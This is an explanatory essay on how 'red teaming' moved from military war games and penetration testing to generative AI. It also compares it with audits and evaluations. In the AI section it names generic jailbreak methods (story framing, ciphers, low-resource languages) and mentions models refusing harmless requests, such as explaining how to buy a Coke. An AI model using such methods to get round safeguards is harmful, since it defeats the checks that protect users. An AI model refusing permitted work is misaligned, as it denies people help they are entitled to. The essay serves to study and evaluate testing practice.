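# How the meaning of red teaming changed from military planning and penetration testing to generative AI

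## What red teaming means and how it differs from other tests

Red teaming means testing a plan, organization or system on its owner's behalf by playing the part of an opponent or dissenter. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "blue" team represented the home side and a "red" team the enemy. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for exercises in which they attack an organization with its permission. Since about 2022, people who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence have also used it, mostly for attempts to make a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or sound) do something its developer does not want.

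Activities now called red teaming can have little in common. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets rules for simulated attacks on banks, testers spend at least twelve weeks trying to break into a bank's live systems while the bank's own security staff know nothing of the test. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid online workers to chat with an AI assistant and get it to say offensive or harmful things. A worker could finish a set of five conversations in half an hour.

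### Red teams and the tests around them

The *red team* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organization. The group aims to improve the organization's security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defenses work. The defenders, called the blue team, must defend the organization over a significant period, in a realistic setting and under rules, according to NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*. Cyber red teaming is an authorized exercise that imitates an attack on an organization's computers, people and premises to test its defenses.

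Several other tests look similar from outside.

| Activity | What people do | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Search systems for known weaknesses and rank them, usually without exploiting them | Which known weaknesses are present |
| Penetration test | Try, with permission, to break into a defined system | That an attacker could exploit particular weaknesses in that system |
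| Cyber red team exercise | Imitate an attacker against a whole organization | Whether the organization would notice and stop that kind of attack |
| Audit | Compare an organization or system with a written standard | Whether it met the standard at that time |
| Evaluation | Assess a system's performance, abilities, weaknesses or effects by a set procedure | How the system did on that measure, under those conditions |

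If a bank server lacks a security update, a vulnerability assessment would list the flaw, and a penetration tester would use it to break in. An auditor would check whether the bank has a policy on updates and follows it. A red team might ignore the flaw, persuade the help desk to reset a password, and see whether anyone notices the intrusion.

Specialists have long distinguished between these activities. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed vulnerability assessments, vulnerability evaluations and red teaming separately in a short paper on military networks, *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001). The ECB objects to relying on penetration tests because they often examine one system in isolation, and so miss how an attacker would combine weaknesses in people, procedures and machines. Red teaming also differs from an audit, in which few people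 volunteer their worst problems because they are being graded. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning by the researchers Wood and Duggan that people who mistake a red team for an audit may share less about possible weaknesses.

Hostile testing can prove that a way into a system exists, but a team that fails to get in has shown only that it did not find one with the time and skill it had. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, likewise observes that people often hear a promise to red team an AI model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe, when it is a promise to try to measure something (CSET, 2025).

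### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

Most AI red teaming concerns language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. It writes an answer by picking one according to those estimates, adding it to the text, and repeating. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with further training and an interface for conversation. The prompt is what the user gives it to work from, usually a typed question or instruction.

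A model's output normally involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Ganguli and colleagues accounted for this in their test by showing the worker two answers at each turn and asking them to choose the more harmful one, which doubled the opportunities to catch a harmful answer.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions for making explosives. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The user might put the request in a story, write it in cipher, or translate it into a language that the safety training hardly covered. If a model answers an innocent question with a slur, that is also a failure, but it isn't a jailbreak, because the model wasn't meant to refuse the question.

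Refusing requests can make a model less useful. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model can be harmless by refusing to help, and Feffer and colleagues mention models that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful answers.

The term "red teaming" is also often applied to capability elicitation, which tests what a model can do rather than whether its safeguards hold. If a tester asks a chatbot for working malicious code and gets nothing useful, either the safeguards worked or the model lacks the ability to write the code, and the two call for different responses. One remedy CSET suggests is to repeat the test on a version of the model without safeguards. If that version writes the code, the safeguards worked in the first test.

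### No single original meaning

The older fields never settled on one meaning of "red teaming", although critics of AI red teaming sometimes judge it against what the term "really" means. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by a Defense Science Board task force, reported "different views about what constitutes a red team" and defined the term broadly as a team that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programs or assumptions.

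The task force counted three kinds of team as red teams. Surrogate adversaries play the enemy in a training battle or an attack on a computer network. They did not all have to think like a real enemy, since the task force included teams that were free to look for any technical means of defeating an American weapon system. Devil's advocates criticize a plan and sometimes propose another. Their work is a form of alternative analysis, which is structured dissent that challenges the assumptions behind a plan or an intelligence judgment, and it need not involve an attack. Advisory boards offer a judgment from outside the organization's normal channels.

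*A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, an Australian defense manual by Kardos and Dexter, moves further from the hacker's sense of the term. It presents red teaming in the context of biases and heuristics, the mental shortcuts that mislead planners, whereas NIST defines it in terms of attackers and security posture.

Writers on AI also disagree about what red teaming means. Microsoft's testers, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), treat AI red teaming as the imitation of real-world attacks on complete working systems, which is close to NIST's sense. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming a critical thinking exercise, which is closer to the Defense Science Board's. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods. CSET adds in a note that some practitioners and researchers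 disagree, because the label has come to include safety testing in which nobody imitates an adversary. A claim that AI developers have abandoned the original meaning is therefore unclear unless it specifies which meaning and who used it.

### Three ways a word's use can change

Semantic drift is a gradual change in what people mean by a word. People arguing about red teaming can easily confuse three changes that have different consequences.

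The term "red teaming" has kept its older meanings while taking on new ones. In the AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers used the term for some early work that was mostly open-ended exploration of what a model could do. As a result, readers now learn less from a company's statement that it has red teamed its product.

People can also start using a word for work on a new object. "Driver" once meant someone who handled horses and now means someone who handles a car, but much of the job carried over. If a team that imitates data thieves switches from attacking a company's network to attacking a chatbot with access to the company's files, its target is new but its practice may be much the same. The team then needs to check which of its old techniques still work.

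People may also keep using a word for its prestige after the practice it described has gone, as with "artisan" on a factory loaf. Applied to AI, the accusation would be that companies say "red teaming" because it suggests skilled attackers and hard-won repairs, when the exercise had neither. The phrase "security theater" describes this change, in which measures make people feel secure while doing little to protect them.

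Each of these changes requires different evidence. Multiple incompatible definitions are enough to show that the term has widened, but not that any particular exercise was hollow. To show that, someone has to examine what the testers did and establish that the practices that earned red teaming its reputation were missing. All three changes can occur in the same field at once, with one company applying a sound method to a new target while another uses the name without the method.

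### Five questions for comparing practices

Definitions will not settle how red teaming differs from other tests, so the comparison has to rest on descriptions of practice. Five questions identify most of the differences: who is the adversary, what is in scope, what counts as success, how independent is the team, and what happens to the findings? They combine points from security sources, mainly the Defense Science Board's account of why red teams fail and the ECB's requirements for a test plan, though neither lists the five together. Feffer and colleagues propose a longer set of questions for AI exercises, in the order organizers have to answer them, and much of it overlaps with these five.

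Nobody can judge whether an attack was realistic without an adversary in mind. Security teams describe that adversary in a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would attack. The ECB expects each scenario to name a type of attacker with an intent, a motivation and goals. Copying such an attacker's goals, resources and methods is called adversary emulation, and it is hard to do well. The Defense Science Board complained of teams that failed to capture the adversary's culture and produced a mirror image of their own side. Resources, including time, matter as much as culture. In the AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported six to seven months of red teaming before release. Whether either period is too short or too long depends on the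 attacker being emulated, who could be a teenager with half an hour to spare or an intelligence service with years.

Scope defines what testers may touch and how. In security work, the parties set it before the test in the rules of engagement, an agreement that covers targets, permitted methods, limits, contacts and reporting. For AI, the main choice is whether to test the model alone or the product around it. According to CSET, most exercises test the model in isolation. As an example of a product, CSET describes an app that passes data between a language model and a weather service or search engine. Testers who probe only the model will miss any failure in that exchange. A narrow scope is still reasonable for a narrow question, as long as nobody presents the answer as a verdict on the whole product.

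Success is easier to define against a bank than against a chatbot. In the ECB's tests, testers aim for "flags", specific targets they agree on with the bank in advance, and the bank does not pass or fail. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and asked the workers to rate their own success from 0 to 4. Many AI studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. The rate depends on the judge, and a low rate can understate the risk from persistent attackers. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

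A red team can have too little independence or too much. The Defense Science Board described red teams that the bureaucracy "captured", teams that tried to work out what their sponsor wanted to hear, and teams so far from the decision that nobody listened. It recommended making teams independent but accountable, with someone senior to protect them. Feffer and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI companies. An internal team has a conflict of interest, so it may never recommend blocking a release, and an external team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce the recommendation.

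The last question is what happens after the test: who receives the findings, who must fix what, whether anyone retests the fix, and whether release depends on it. This matters because a reported jailbreak leaves the product exposed until someone fixes it. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for banks, test reports should cover every attack action, the weaknesses the testers found, the attacks the defenders detected, the root causes and the recommended repairs. The Defense Science Board wanted a process in which managers seriously consider a red team's output and can act on it in time, though it did not insist that they accept it. Feffer and colleagues would have AI developers state who is in charge of each repair and how they will check that it worked.

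## Military planning and intelligence, 1960s to 2000s

### Where the name came from

Americans began using the term "red team" in the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, also set up a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. Neither of McNamara's teams played an enemy, so people were already using the term more broadly soon after it appeared.

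*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces the term further back, to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy, and the paper credits these colors with establishing the concept of a red team. The game is an ancestor of the practice, since officers played it against an opponent who was trying to beat them. The evidence that it is also the source of the name is weaker, because the paper relies on later accounts and two games can share a color scheme without one having copied the other. For Americans in the 1960s, the red flags of Communist states were a more obvious reason to make the Soviet side red. Warsaw Pact forces used the same two colors and called themselves red, which would be odd if red had simply meant "enemy". The Prussian origin of the name is a guess unless someone finds a document that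 connects RAND's teams with the Prussian pieces.

In 2003 the Defense Science Board said that the current use of the term red teaming was "relatively new" but that the practice was old. One of its examples was a series of war games at the US Naval War College between 1923 and 1935. The games showed that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships, which influenced what the Navy bought.

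### Playing the enemy

A war game usually runs in rounds. The organizers write a scenario and give each side forces and aims. Each side plans in secret, knowing only what it could learn from its own scouts, sensors and news reports. After both have moved, umpires or a computer model determine the results, and the sides plan again from the new position. When the game ends, the players compare what they intended with what happened. Blue learns most when red is free to do something blue has not prepared for and the umpires do not overturn the result.

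Organizers also have to decide how much a red team should know about the side it is testing. American missile defense agencies tried both extremes, according to the Defense Science Board. One of their red teams consisted entirely of British citizens, who studied the American system from foreign and unclassified American sources and had no direct contact with its builders. A team with no inside knowledge can show what an outsider could work out. Other teams looked for weaknesses in the system itself, which required constant, detailed exchanges with the builders. A well-informed team has a better chance of finding a flaw deep in the design, but the board found that these exchanges were difficult to keep up, despite good intentions.

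In 1984 the US Navy formed a unit of 14 men to test the security of its own bases by staging attacks on them. Nearly all the men were former members of the commando unit SEAL Team Six, and their commander, Richard Marcinko, called the unit Red Cell. They would scout a base, break in, plant dummy explosives on whatever they could reach, film what they did and then debrief the base's officers. At New London, Connecticut, in June 1985, they photographed the dry docks from a small boat flying a Soviet flag and planted a dummy bomb in a submarine's control room.

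Red Cell also showed why staged attacks need limits that the attackers respect. In March 1986, during an exercise at a Navy weapons station in California, members of the team abducted the station's civilian security chief outside his home and held him for 30 hours. He later sued, alleging that they had beaten him. Any weakness the abduction exposed was clear within minutes, so continuing to hold him taught the Navy nothing more about the base. Military testers later extended staged attacks to computer networks, as in the Eligible Receiver exercise of 1997.

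### Arguing against the plan

Israel adopted alternative analysis after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria nearly took the country by surprise despite ample signs of a coming attack. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely", whose standing duty was to argue against the prevailing assessment. The film *World War Z* turned the idea into a "tenth man" rule: if nine people agree, the tenth must disagree. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes that version as somewhat fictionalized.

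The CIA founded a Red Cell after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Unlike Marcinko's unit of the same name, it worked on paper, thinking up attacks and outcomes that analysts might ordinarily have dismissed. The US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach officers and officials to question assumptions and bring contrary views into planning. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* credits the school with turning an ad hoc practice into a systematic method.

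For cases in which the future of a whole organization is in doubt, the Defense Science Board set out the work in steps:

1. Establish how urgent the problem is, with evidence that colleagues can debate.
2. Develop alternatives, with their likely results, costs and opponents, and compare them with carrying on as before.
3. Collect opposing views, including valid concerns that people are reluctant to voice.
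4. Lead the discussion toward a solution that meets the need, even if it isn't the one leaders would prefer politically.
5. Plan the change, help to run it until the organization can take over, and disband.

The last two steps go well beyond criticism, and a team that carries out its own recommendation is no longer an independent critic of it.

The board's simplest example comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, President Kennedy's advisers disagreed over the State Department's draft reply to a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy sent his brother Robert and his counsel Ted Sorensen into another room to write a rival draft, compared the two, and signed theirs. The board classed this as successful red teaming some forty years later, so by then the label was also being applied to past events.

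Another example is the commission on the ballistic missile threat that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998. Its members examined the same data as the intelligence agencies but asked how else a hostile country might get a long-range missile, and reached different conclusions about the threat. The board judged that the commission had perhaps affected the management of missile defense more than any other outside red team.

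Dissent of this kind is harder to judge than an attack. Marcinko's men could be judged by whether they reached the submarine, but an analyst who argues against a forecast may reason well and still be wrong, and a leader may learn from the argument while rejecting it. A sponsor can therefore more easily ignore the team and claim to have listened.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Playing the enemy can also become an empty exercise, as the red commander in Millennium Challenge 2002 complained. The US Joint Forces Command ran this war game from July 24 to August 15, 2002, at a cost of about $250 million. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the purpose as assessing "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for fighting wars, and its supporting ideas. These included "effects-based operations", which combined military force with diplomacy, information and other kinds of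 national power, and "operational net assessment", a broad study of the enemy as a system of connected parts. More than 13,500 military personnel took part, some in live maneuvers and others in computer simulations.

The scenario for Millennium Challenge 2002 was set in 2007. Blue was an American force. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played a general on the red side who held disputed islands in the Persian Gulf. Much of what outsiders know of the game comes from Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which he wrote as the exercise was ending. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, a nonprofit that seeks the release of government records, requested the document in 2013 and received a partly censored copy eleven years later, as he recounts in The Spokesman-Review.

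Van Riper expected an attack. Blue had rejected two attempts to open talks and issued demands with a July 27 deadline, and early that morning a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf. He decided to strike first. To keep blue from intercepting his orders, he sent the most sensitive ones by courier, and his airfields signaled to pilots with lights instead of radio. According to a report summarized by OODA Loop, a security news site, red used fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft to fire cruise missiles at a fleet of 16 ships. The simulated barrage overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis radar and sank all 16 ships in one day. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports that the defeat took ten minutes.

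Van Riper's own report only partly supports the archive's title, which presents this as a victory for low technology. He attributed the victory to a combined attack by ships, aircraft and missiles, and listed small boats, the fishing fleet and captured freighters among the assets that had "minimal effects".

The controllers then reduced blue's losses. A retired Navy officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare had assessed the damage ship by ship and counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of either type. According to Van Riper, they based their figures on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise." He also reported that a flaw in the simulation had favored his own side by preventing some of blue's missiles from shooting down missiles fired from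 aircraft. But when the officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, his count fell by only one ship.

Red had been under restrictions before it fired anything. It had to justify every capability it wanted in detail, while blue had weapons still in development, including an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, blue fired 67 more interceptors than would have been available even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Red could not attack blue's forces on their way to the Gulf. It also could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because blue's side lacked the staff to play around the clock.

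From July 29 the exercise director sent orders to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The director said this was because blue had not yet created the conditions for its landings, and the simulation had to match what live troops were about to do. According to messages that Van Riper quotes, red was to switch on its air-defense radars and absorb the expected blue strikes, then switch the radars off if the strikes failed. The director also refused to let red use chemical weapons. On August 5, when blue judged that it could not assemble enough force to take four islands, the controllers had red script a surrender on two of them. Blue could not find the red general in the simulation, so a script supplied his location each day until his planned death on August 9.

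Van Riper assessed how damaging each restriction was, and rated the one-sided news coverage, for instance, as a minor problem. He objected mainly that after July 29 blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who could win. He concluded that the command could present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise, and that any claim beyond that was "not credible".

The organizers answered that he had misunderstood the purpose of the game. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters that Red could think freely, but that no exercise can leave a side unconstrained, because time, troops and equipment run out (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Congress had required live forces as well as simulation. Controllers could not reset live troops as quickly as simulated units, and the services could spare some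 of their equipment only briefly because they needed it for operations after September 11. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, insisted that "the money was well spent", according to Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002).

Some later writers defend the reset too. *Naval Gazing* (2018), a blog on naval history, points out that nobody holds such an exercise to see who wins, so if one side does something that would end it early, it makes sense to learn the lesson, reset and continue. It adds that artificial conditions can affect the result, since a carrier group in a real war can move freely and hide. Micah Zenko, who wrote *Red Team* (2015), interviewed most of the senior officials involved. In *War on the Rocks*, he objects that the usual story comes from Van Riper alone, and argues that the failings were inevitable given the demands of Congress, confusion over the objectives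 and shifting lines of authority. Van Riper's report, since released, doesn't fully answer Zenko's objection because it is still one man's account, but the controllers' messages in it are evidence of what they ordered.

Bringing the ships back was defensible, because thousands of people were waiting to train and the blue team could have studied the sinking and carried on. Using the rest of the game as a test is harder to defend. When the controllers decide which radars work and which garrisons surrender, the blue team's victory is no evidence that its concepts would succeed against an enemy making his own choices. The Defense Science Board, which had no part in running the game, similarly called it "more demonstration than experiment" in 2003. Yet U.S. Joint Forces Command described the game in the final report as the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

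The command did not approve everything it had tested. Kernan, its commander, told the reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment. Van Riper had seen no evidence of benefits from either, but Kernan held them back mainly because the methods and software needed more work.

### Captured, ignored or run for show

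Red teaming in name only is thus older than AI red teaming. In Millennium Challenge, the host took control of its red team by giving orders in place of the team's commander. Such control is usually less visible. Members of the Defense Science Board task force recalled that red teams they had served on had rarely been given a clear objective, which leaves a team to guess what its sponsor wants.

A red team can also do good work without clearly influencing the program it serves. In the early 1990s the American missile defense program began asking small groups of young officers and engineers to design, and often build, countermeasures to missile defenses. They used ordinary tools and electronics and had no access to secret information. The groups completed more than a dozen projects, and several of their devices worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the work had much effect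 on the program.

The board's example of a game run for show is the Japanese rehearsal of the attack on Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. The staff of the Combined Fleet spent four days on it in May 1942. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside every ruling by the umpires that went against the Japanese side, and many officers who disliked the plan kept quiet. The game still raised the right question when someone asked how the Japanese carriers would respond if American carriers appeared on their flank. The answer was vague, and because nobody had the job of preparing a better one, the Japanese still had none when American carriers did appear there during the battle.

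As a contrast, the board described a Navy program, begun in the early 1970s, whose analysts looked for ways an enemy might find or destroy American missile submarines. The analysts had steady funding and full access to details of the submarines. They answered to a senior official who was outside the submarine program's management but could order corrections.

Few organizations offer those conditions, and the board observed that those most in need of red teaming are often hostile to it. Many sponsors call in a red team after they have spent too much to change course, but a red team that attacks too early can kill a promising idea. Representatives of Joint Forces Command told the task force that they wanted red teams involved before large sums, egos and careers were committed to a concept. The board recommended that the secretary of defense make red teaming routine in the department. Five years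 later, the board was still urging the Pentagon to use red teams at every level, in a study described in *New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (2009).

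## Computer security: from tiger teams to threat-led tests, 1970s to today

### Tiger teams and Multics

In the 1970s, computer specialists used "tiger team" to mean a group that tried to break into a computer system at its owner's request. The US military had good reason to want such groups, since many people shared each computer and no system met the military's rules for handling classified documents.

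Multics was an operating system, the software that controls a computer and divides its time and storage among users. It was a demanding target because its designers had given it many features for privacy and security. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes an attempt to defeat those features between March 1972 and June 1973. Paul Karger was then a second lieutenant in the US Air Force and Roger Schell a major. The Air Force did the work in-house.

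Multics kept its programs in "rings". A program in an inner ring could reach sensitive data, while a program in an outer ring had to send a request to an inner one, giving the data's location. The inner program had to check that the request was legitimate. On the older 645 computer, software handled these checks, and a bug in the handling of requests let attackers bypass them.

In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered the individual flaws found in the evaluation much less important than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protection. Their examples were trap doors, which are hidden ways into a system, and Trojan horses, which are programs that appear useful but secretly do harm. An intruder who plants a trap door can return after the owner repairs the flaw that first let him in, so repairing every flaw on a tester's list is not enough if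 an attacker has already broken in.

Karger and Schell called their work a vulnerability analysis in 1974 and a vulnerability assessment in 2002, although many specialists now use those terms to mean looking for weaknesses without attacking the system.

### Eligible Receiver 97

From June 9 to 13, 1997, the US Department of Defense had a red team attack its networks. The exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, was part of a program of "no-notice" exercises, which units do not know about in advance. The red team came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, and played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba.

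The team had no inside information and had to study its targets electronically before attacking them. A declassified Pentagon briefing, *Eligible Receiver 97*, records that all the attacks used commonly available hacker tools. The Pentagon therefore could not dismiss a successful attack as possible only with the NSA's secret methods. But the team was skilled, and an ordinary hacker with the same tools might have been much less successful.

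According to the briefing, the team broke into computer systems, changed and removed data, denied service to users, interrupted e-mail and disrupted telephone service. The main criticisms were about the defenders' organization: there was no structure or process to coordinate the defense of the department's networks, national decision-making was too slow for the attacks, and there was little ability to detect or assess them.

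Intelligence staff had a list of 150 possible signs of information warfare, including reports of viruses and of outsiders holding passwords. *National Pride*, a set of exercise slides by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, marked 25 of the signs as active, including 10 of the 50 that concerned attacks on computer networks. The slides were part of the exercise's scenario, so the count does not measure how much of the NSA's activity anyone noticed. The later briefing judged the warning process inadequate.

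Accounts of the exercise differ on civilian targets. Some say the team took control of power grids and emergency telephone systems in nine American cities. Martelle, in *Eligible Receiver 97*, an introduction to the declassified records, writes more cautiously that the team "demonstrated the ability" to compromise civilian infrastructure networks, but actually penetrated military ones and seriously degraded command and control. He also reports that the exercise may have included a physical part, with mock terrorist attacks that built on what the red team had learned. One of the events was the hijacking of a ship called the *National Pride*.

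Senior officials heard about the results within weeks. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of slides made after the exercise, lists briefings for the heads of the major military commands on June 25, a presidential commission on critical infrastructure on June 26, the armed services on July 2 and the secretary of defense on July 3.

The effects of Eligible Receiver are harder to establish. One early result was the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, which the Pentagon created in December 1998 and which filled the gap in coordination that the briefing had identified. US Cyber Command, often described as a direct result of the exercise, did not start work until 2010. The exercise probably made officials act sooner, but it was not the sole cause of either organization. Real intruders, who turned out to be teenagers, had broken into military computers in February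 1998, and the presidential commission was at work before the exercise began.

### Sandia's red team and why it was not an audit

Red teams also attacked systems that were still being designed. In 1996, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for work on nuclear weapons, formed the Information Design Assurance Red Team (IDART) to do this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was among its main sponsors. Two of its members, Bradley Wood and Ruth Duggan, described the team's process and how it was used on five research projects in *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (2000). They considered red teaming especially useful during development, when designers can still change a system easily.

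The process starts with the harm the system's owner most fears. According to a fact sheet from IDART, the team identifies these "nightmare consequences", studies the target, looks for weaknesses that could lead to them, and gives the owner a prioritized list of remedies. Weaknesses that lead to nothing serious get lower priority. At a hospital, for example, the team might worry more about a flaw that let an intruder change patients' recorded blood types than about one that exposed the cafeteria menu.

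The team also had to decide whose behavior to imitate. Its members studied real attacks to work out what capabilities each had required, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. They concentrated on imitating small states, which have more resources than a lone hacker. Wood spoke on a panel at the NDSS Symposium, *Red Teaming and Network Security*, whose organizers said that analysts who model an adversary's behavior can find weaknesses that might otherwise go undetected.

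Wood and Duggan's warning against treating a red team as an audit fits this way of working, because IDART needed the system's owners to explain how it worked and what they feared. In *Keep telling yourself*, a Sandia news release about the group, Duggan also reported that it had found specific weaknesses in every system it examined, including those of two very large corporations and several government agencies. If every system fails, its owners learn more from a ranking of its weaknesses than from an audit's grade.

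### How a penetration test differs from a red team exercise

Penetration testers and red teams may use the same tools, but organizations hire them for different purposes. Suppose a bank buys new software for approving loans. A penetration tester might get two weeks and a test account to find as many exploitable weaknesses in the software as possible. A red team might be asked to alter a customer's balance. It needs only one way to do that, which could be through a badly protected supplier, an unlocked office or a trusting employee, and might not involve the loan software at all.

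The penetration tester's report is therefore the better guide to the faults in that software. The red team will miss many faults, even in systems it passes through, because looking for each extra one takes time and adds to the risk of being detected. Its report better shows whether an attacker could combine separate minor weaknesses to move through the bank's systems.

Secrecy matters more in a red team exercise than in a penetration test because the exercise also tests detection and response. The bank's security staff usually know about a penetration test. If they notice the tester and block the connection, they mainly interrupt the work, and a manager may ask them to unblock it. Staff are not told about a red team exercise, so if they block the red team, the bank learns that they can spot that kind of intrusion and how long it took them. Warning them would spoil this measurement, since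 people watch more closely when they expect an attack.

Specialists disagree on whether penetration testing is a kind of red teaming. The ECB treats penetration tests and red team tests as separate activities, but a later Sandia program listed penetration testing as one of eight kinds of red teaming, along with benchmarking and hypothesis testing, according to the technology magazine eWeek. IDART's work with designers also lacked the secrecy that many specialists now expect of a red team.

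European law adds to the confusion by requiring some financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", a requirement they can meet with what the ECB calls a red team test. A buyer can tell more about which service a supplier is offering by asking whether the defenders will know about the test than by reading its name.

### Rules of engagement and the ATT&CK catalogue

Imitating a criminal is lawful only with the owner's permission, and the rules of engagement put the limits of that permission in writing.

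Some limits protect the test itself. NSA's *CDX Red Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016), written for a network defense training exercise, banned the attackers from targeting the scoring server and the machines that monitored the network. Altering the score would not have tested the defenders. The rules also let the referees, called the "White Cell", place user accounts off-limits.

Other limits protect people and equipment. The ECB's guidance calls for contracts that forbid testers to destroy equipment without authorization, deliberately interrupt a bank's critical services, disclose the results, or blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. Marcinko's Red Cell, whose members held a security chief for 30 hours, would have broken such rules. The US Department of Defense's standing policy for its own teams, *DoDI 8585.01*, covers their authority, the skills they must demonstrate, the risks of an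 exercise, the reporting of findings, and "deconfliction", which means ensuring that a test does not interfere with other operations.

A team that wants to copy a particular attacker within these limits needs to know how that attacker behaves. Many teams consult ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. The catalogue groups attackers' actions by purpose, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Under each purpose, it lists methods that investigators have seen intruders use, with the names of groups known to have used them.

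A red team can use the catalogue to choose a group and copy its habits. Defenders can use it to mark the methods they can detect. The shared name for each action makes it easier for the two sides to match entries in the attackers' log with alarms when they meet afterwards.

A team may also be tempted to work through the catalogue item by item, and could try dozens of methods without showing that any combination of them reaches something valuable. The entries cover only behavior that somebody has noticed and reported. The ECB warns against copying past attacks too closely and expects testers to combine the methods of several relevant attackers.

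### One engagement at a bank

The ECB's TIBER-EU framework is a detailed example of the cyber practice that some critics in 2025 wanted AI red teaming to return to. The bank in this account is imaginary, a large one that runs a payments service, but the procedure is what the ECB prescribes.

A financial authority notifies the bank that a test will take place and assigns a test manager. The test manager monitors the test and can refuse to recognize it if someone breaks its secrecy or the testers are not competent enough. The bank appoints a control team, a small group of trusted staff who run the test from inside. Everyone else at the bank belongs to the blue team and does not know about the test. The blue team also includes outside suppliers' staff who have not been told about it. The participants refer to the bank by a code name.

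Preparation can take up to six months. The bank lists its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, services or legal compliance. The ECB suggests including at most ten in one test, and the bank must explain any omission. For each system behind the payments service, the control team sets at least one flag, such as showing that the testers could alter a payment instruction. The testers may start from any part of the bank's network, not only the payment computers, because a real thief could do the same.

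The bank also hires a threat intelligence firm, which must always be external, and a red team. Some institutions can use their own staff as testers in exceptional cases, but banks that the ECB classes as significant cannot. Because the attack targets systems that customers are using, the control team checks that the bank can restore them from backups, and it may halt the test at any time. Some of the team's members are at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so they can stop an employee's report of the attack from reaching the police.

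The intelligence firm then spends about four to six weeks finding out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and ways into the buildings. Real attackers may have months for this and may break the law, so the bank can partly compensate by supplying information that a patient attacker could have found. In the ECB's experience, banks gain more from a test when they share more information.

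The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals. One must include a threat to the availability of a service, one a threat to the integrity of data and one a threat to confidentiality. One scenario, but no more, may depart from the evidence about known attackers so that testers can try methods nobody has seen yet. The ECB calls this "scenario-X".

The red team takes another two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan. For each scenario, the plan describes the attacker, the flags, the expected route and the schedule. It also includes limits on deceiving employees and measures to protect their privacy. The control team and the test manager must both approve it.

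The attack lasts at least twelve weeks. The testers gather information, prepare their tools, break into a system or trick an employee, and move between systems toward the flags. They report to the control team and the test manager at least weekly. If a route fails, they may invent another, because the ECB does not treat the scenarios as a script. Van Riper said he had lost this freedom in Millennium Challenge.

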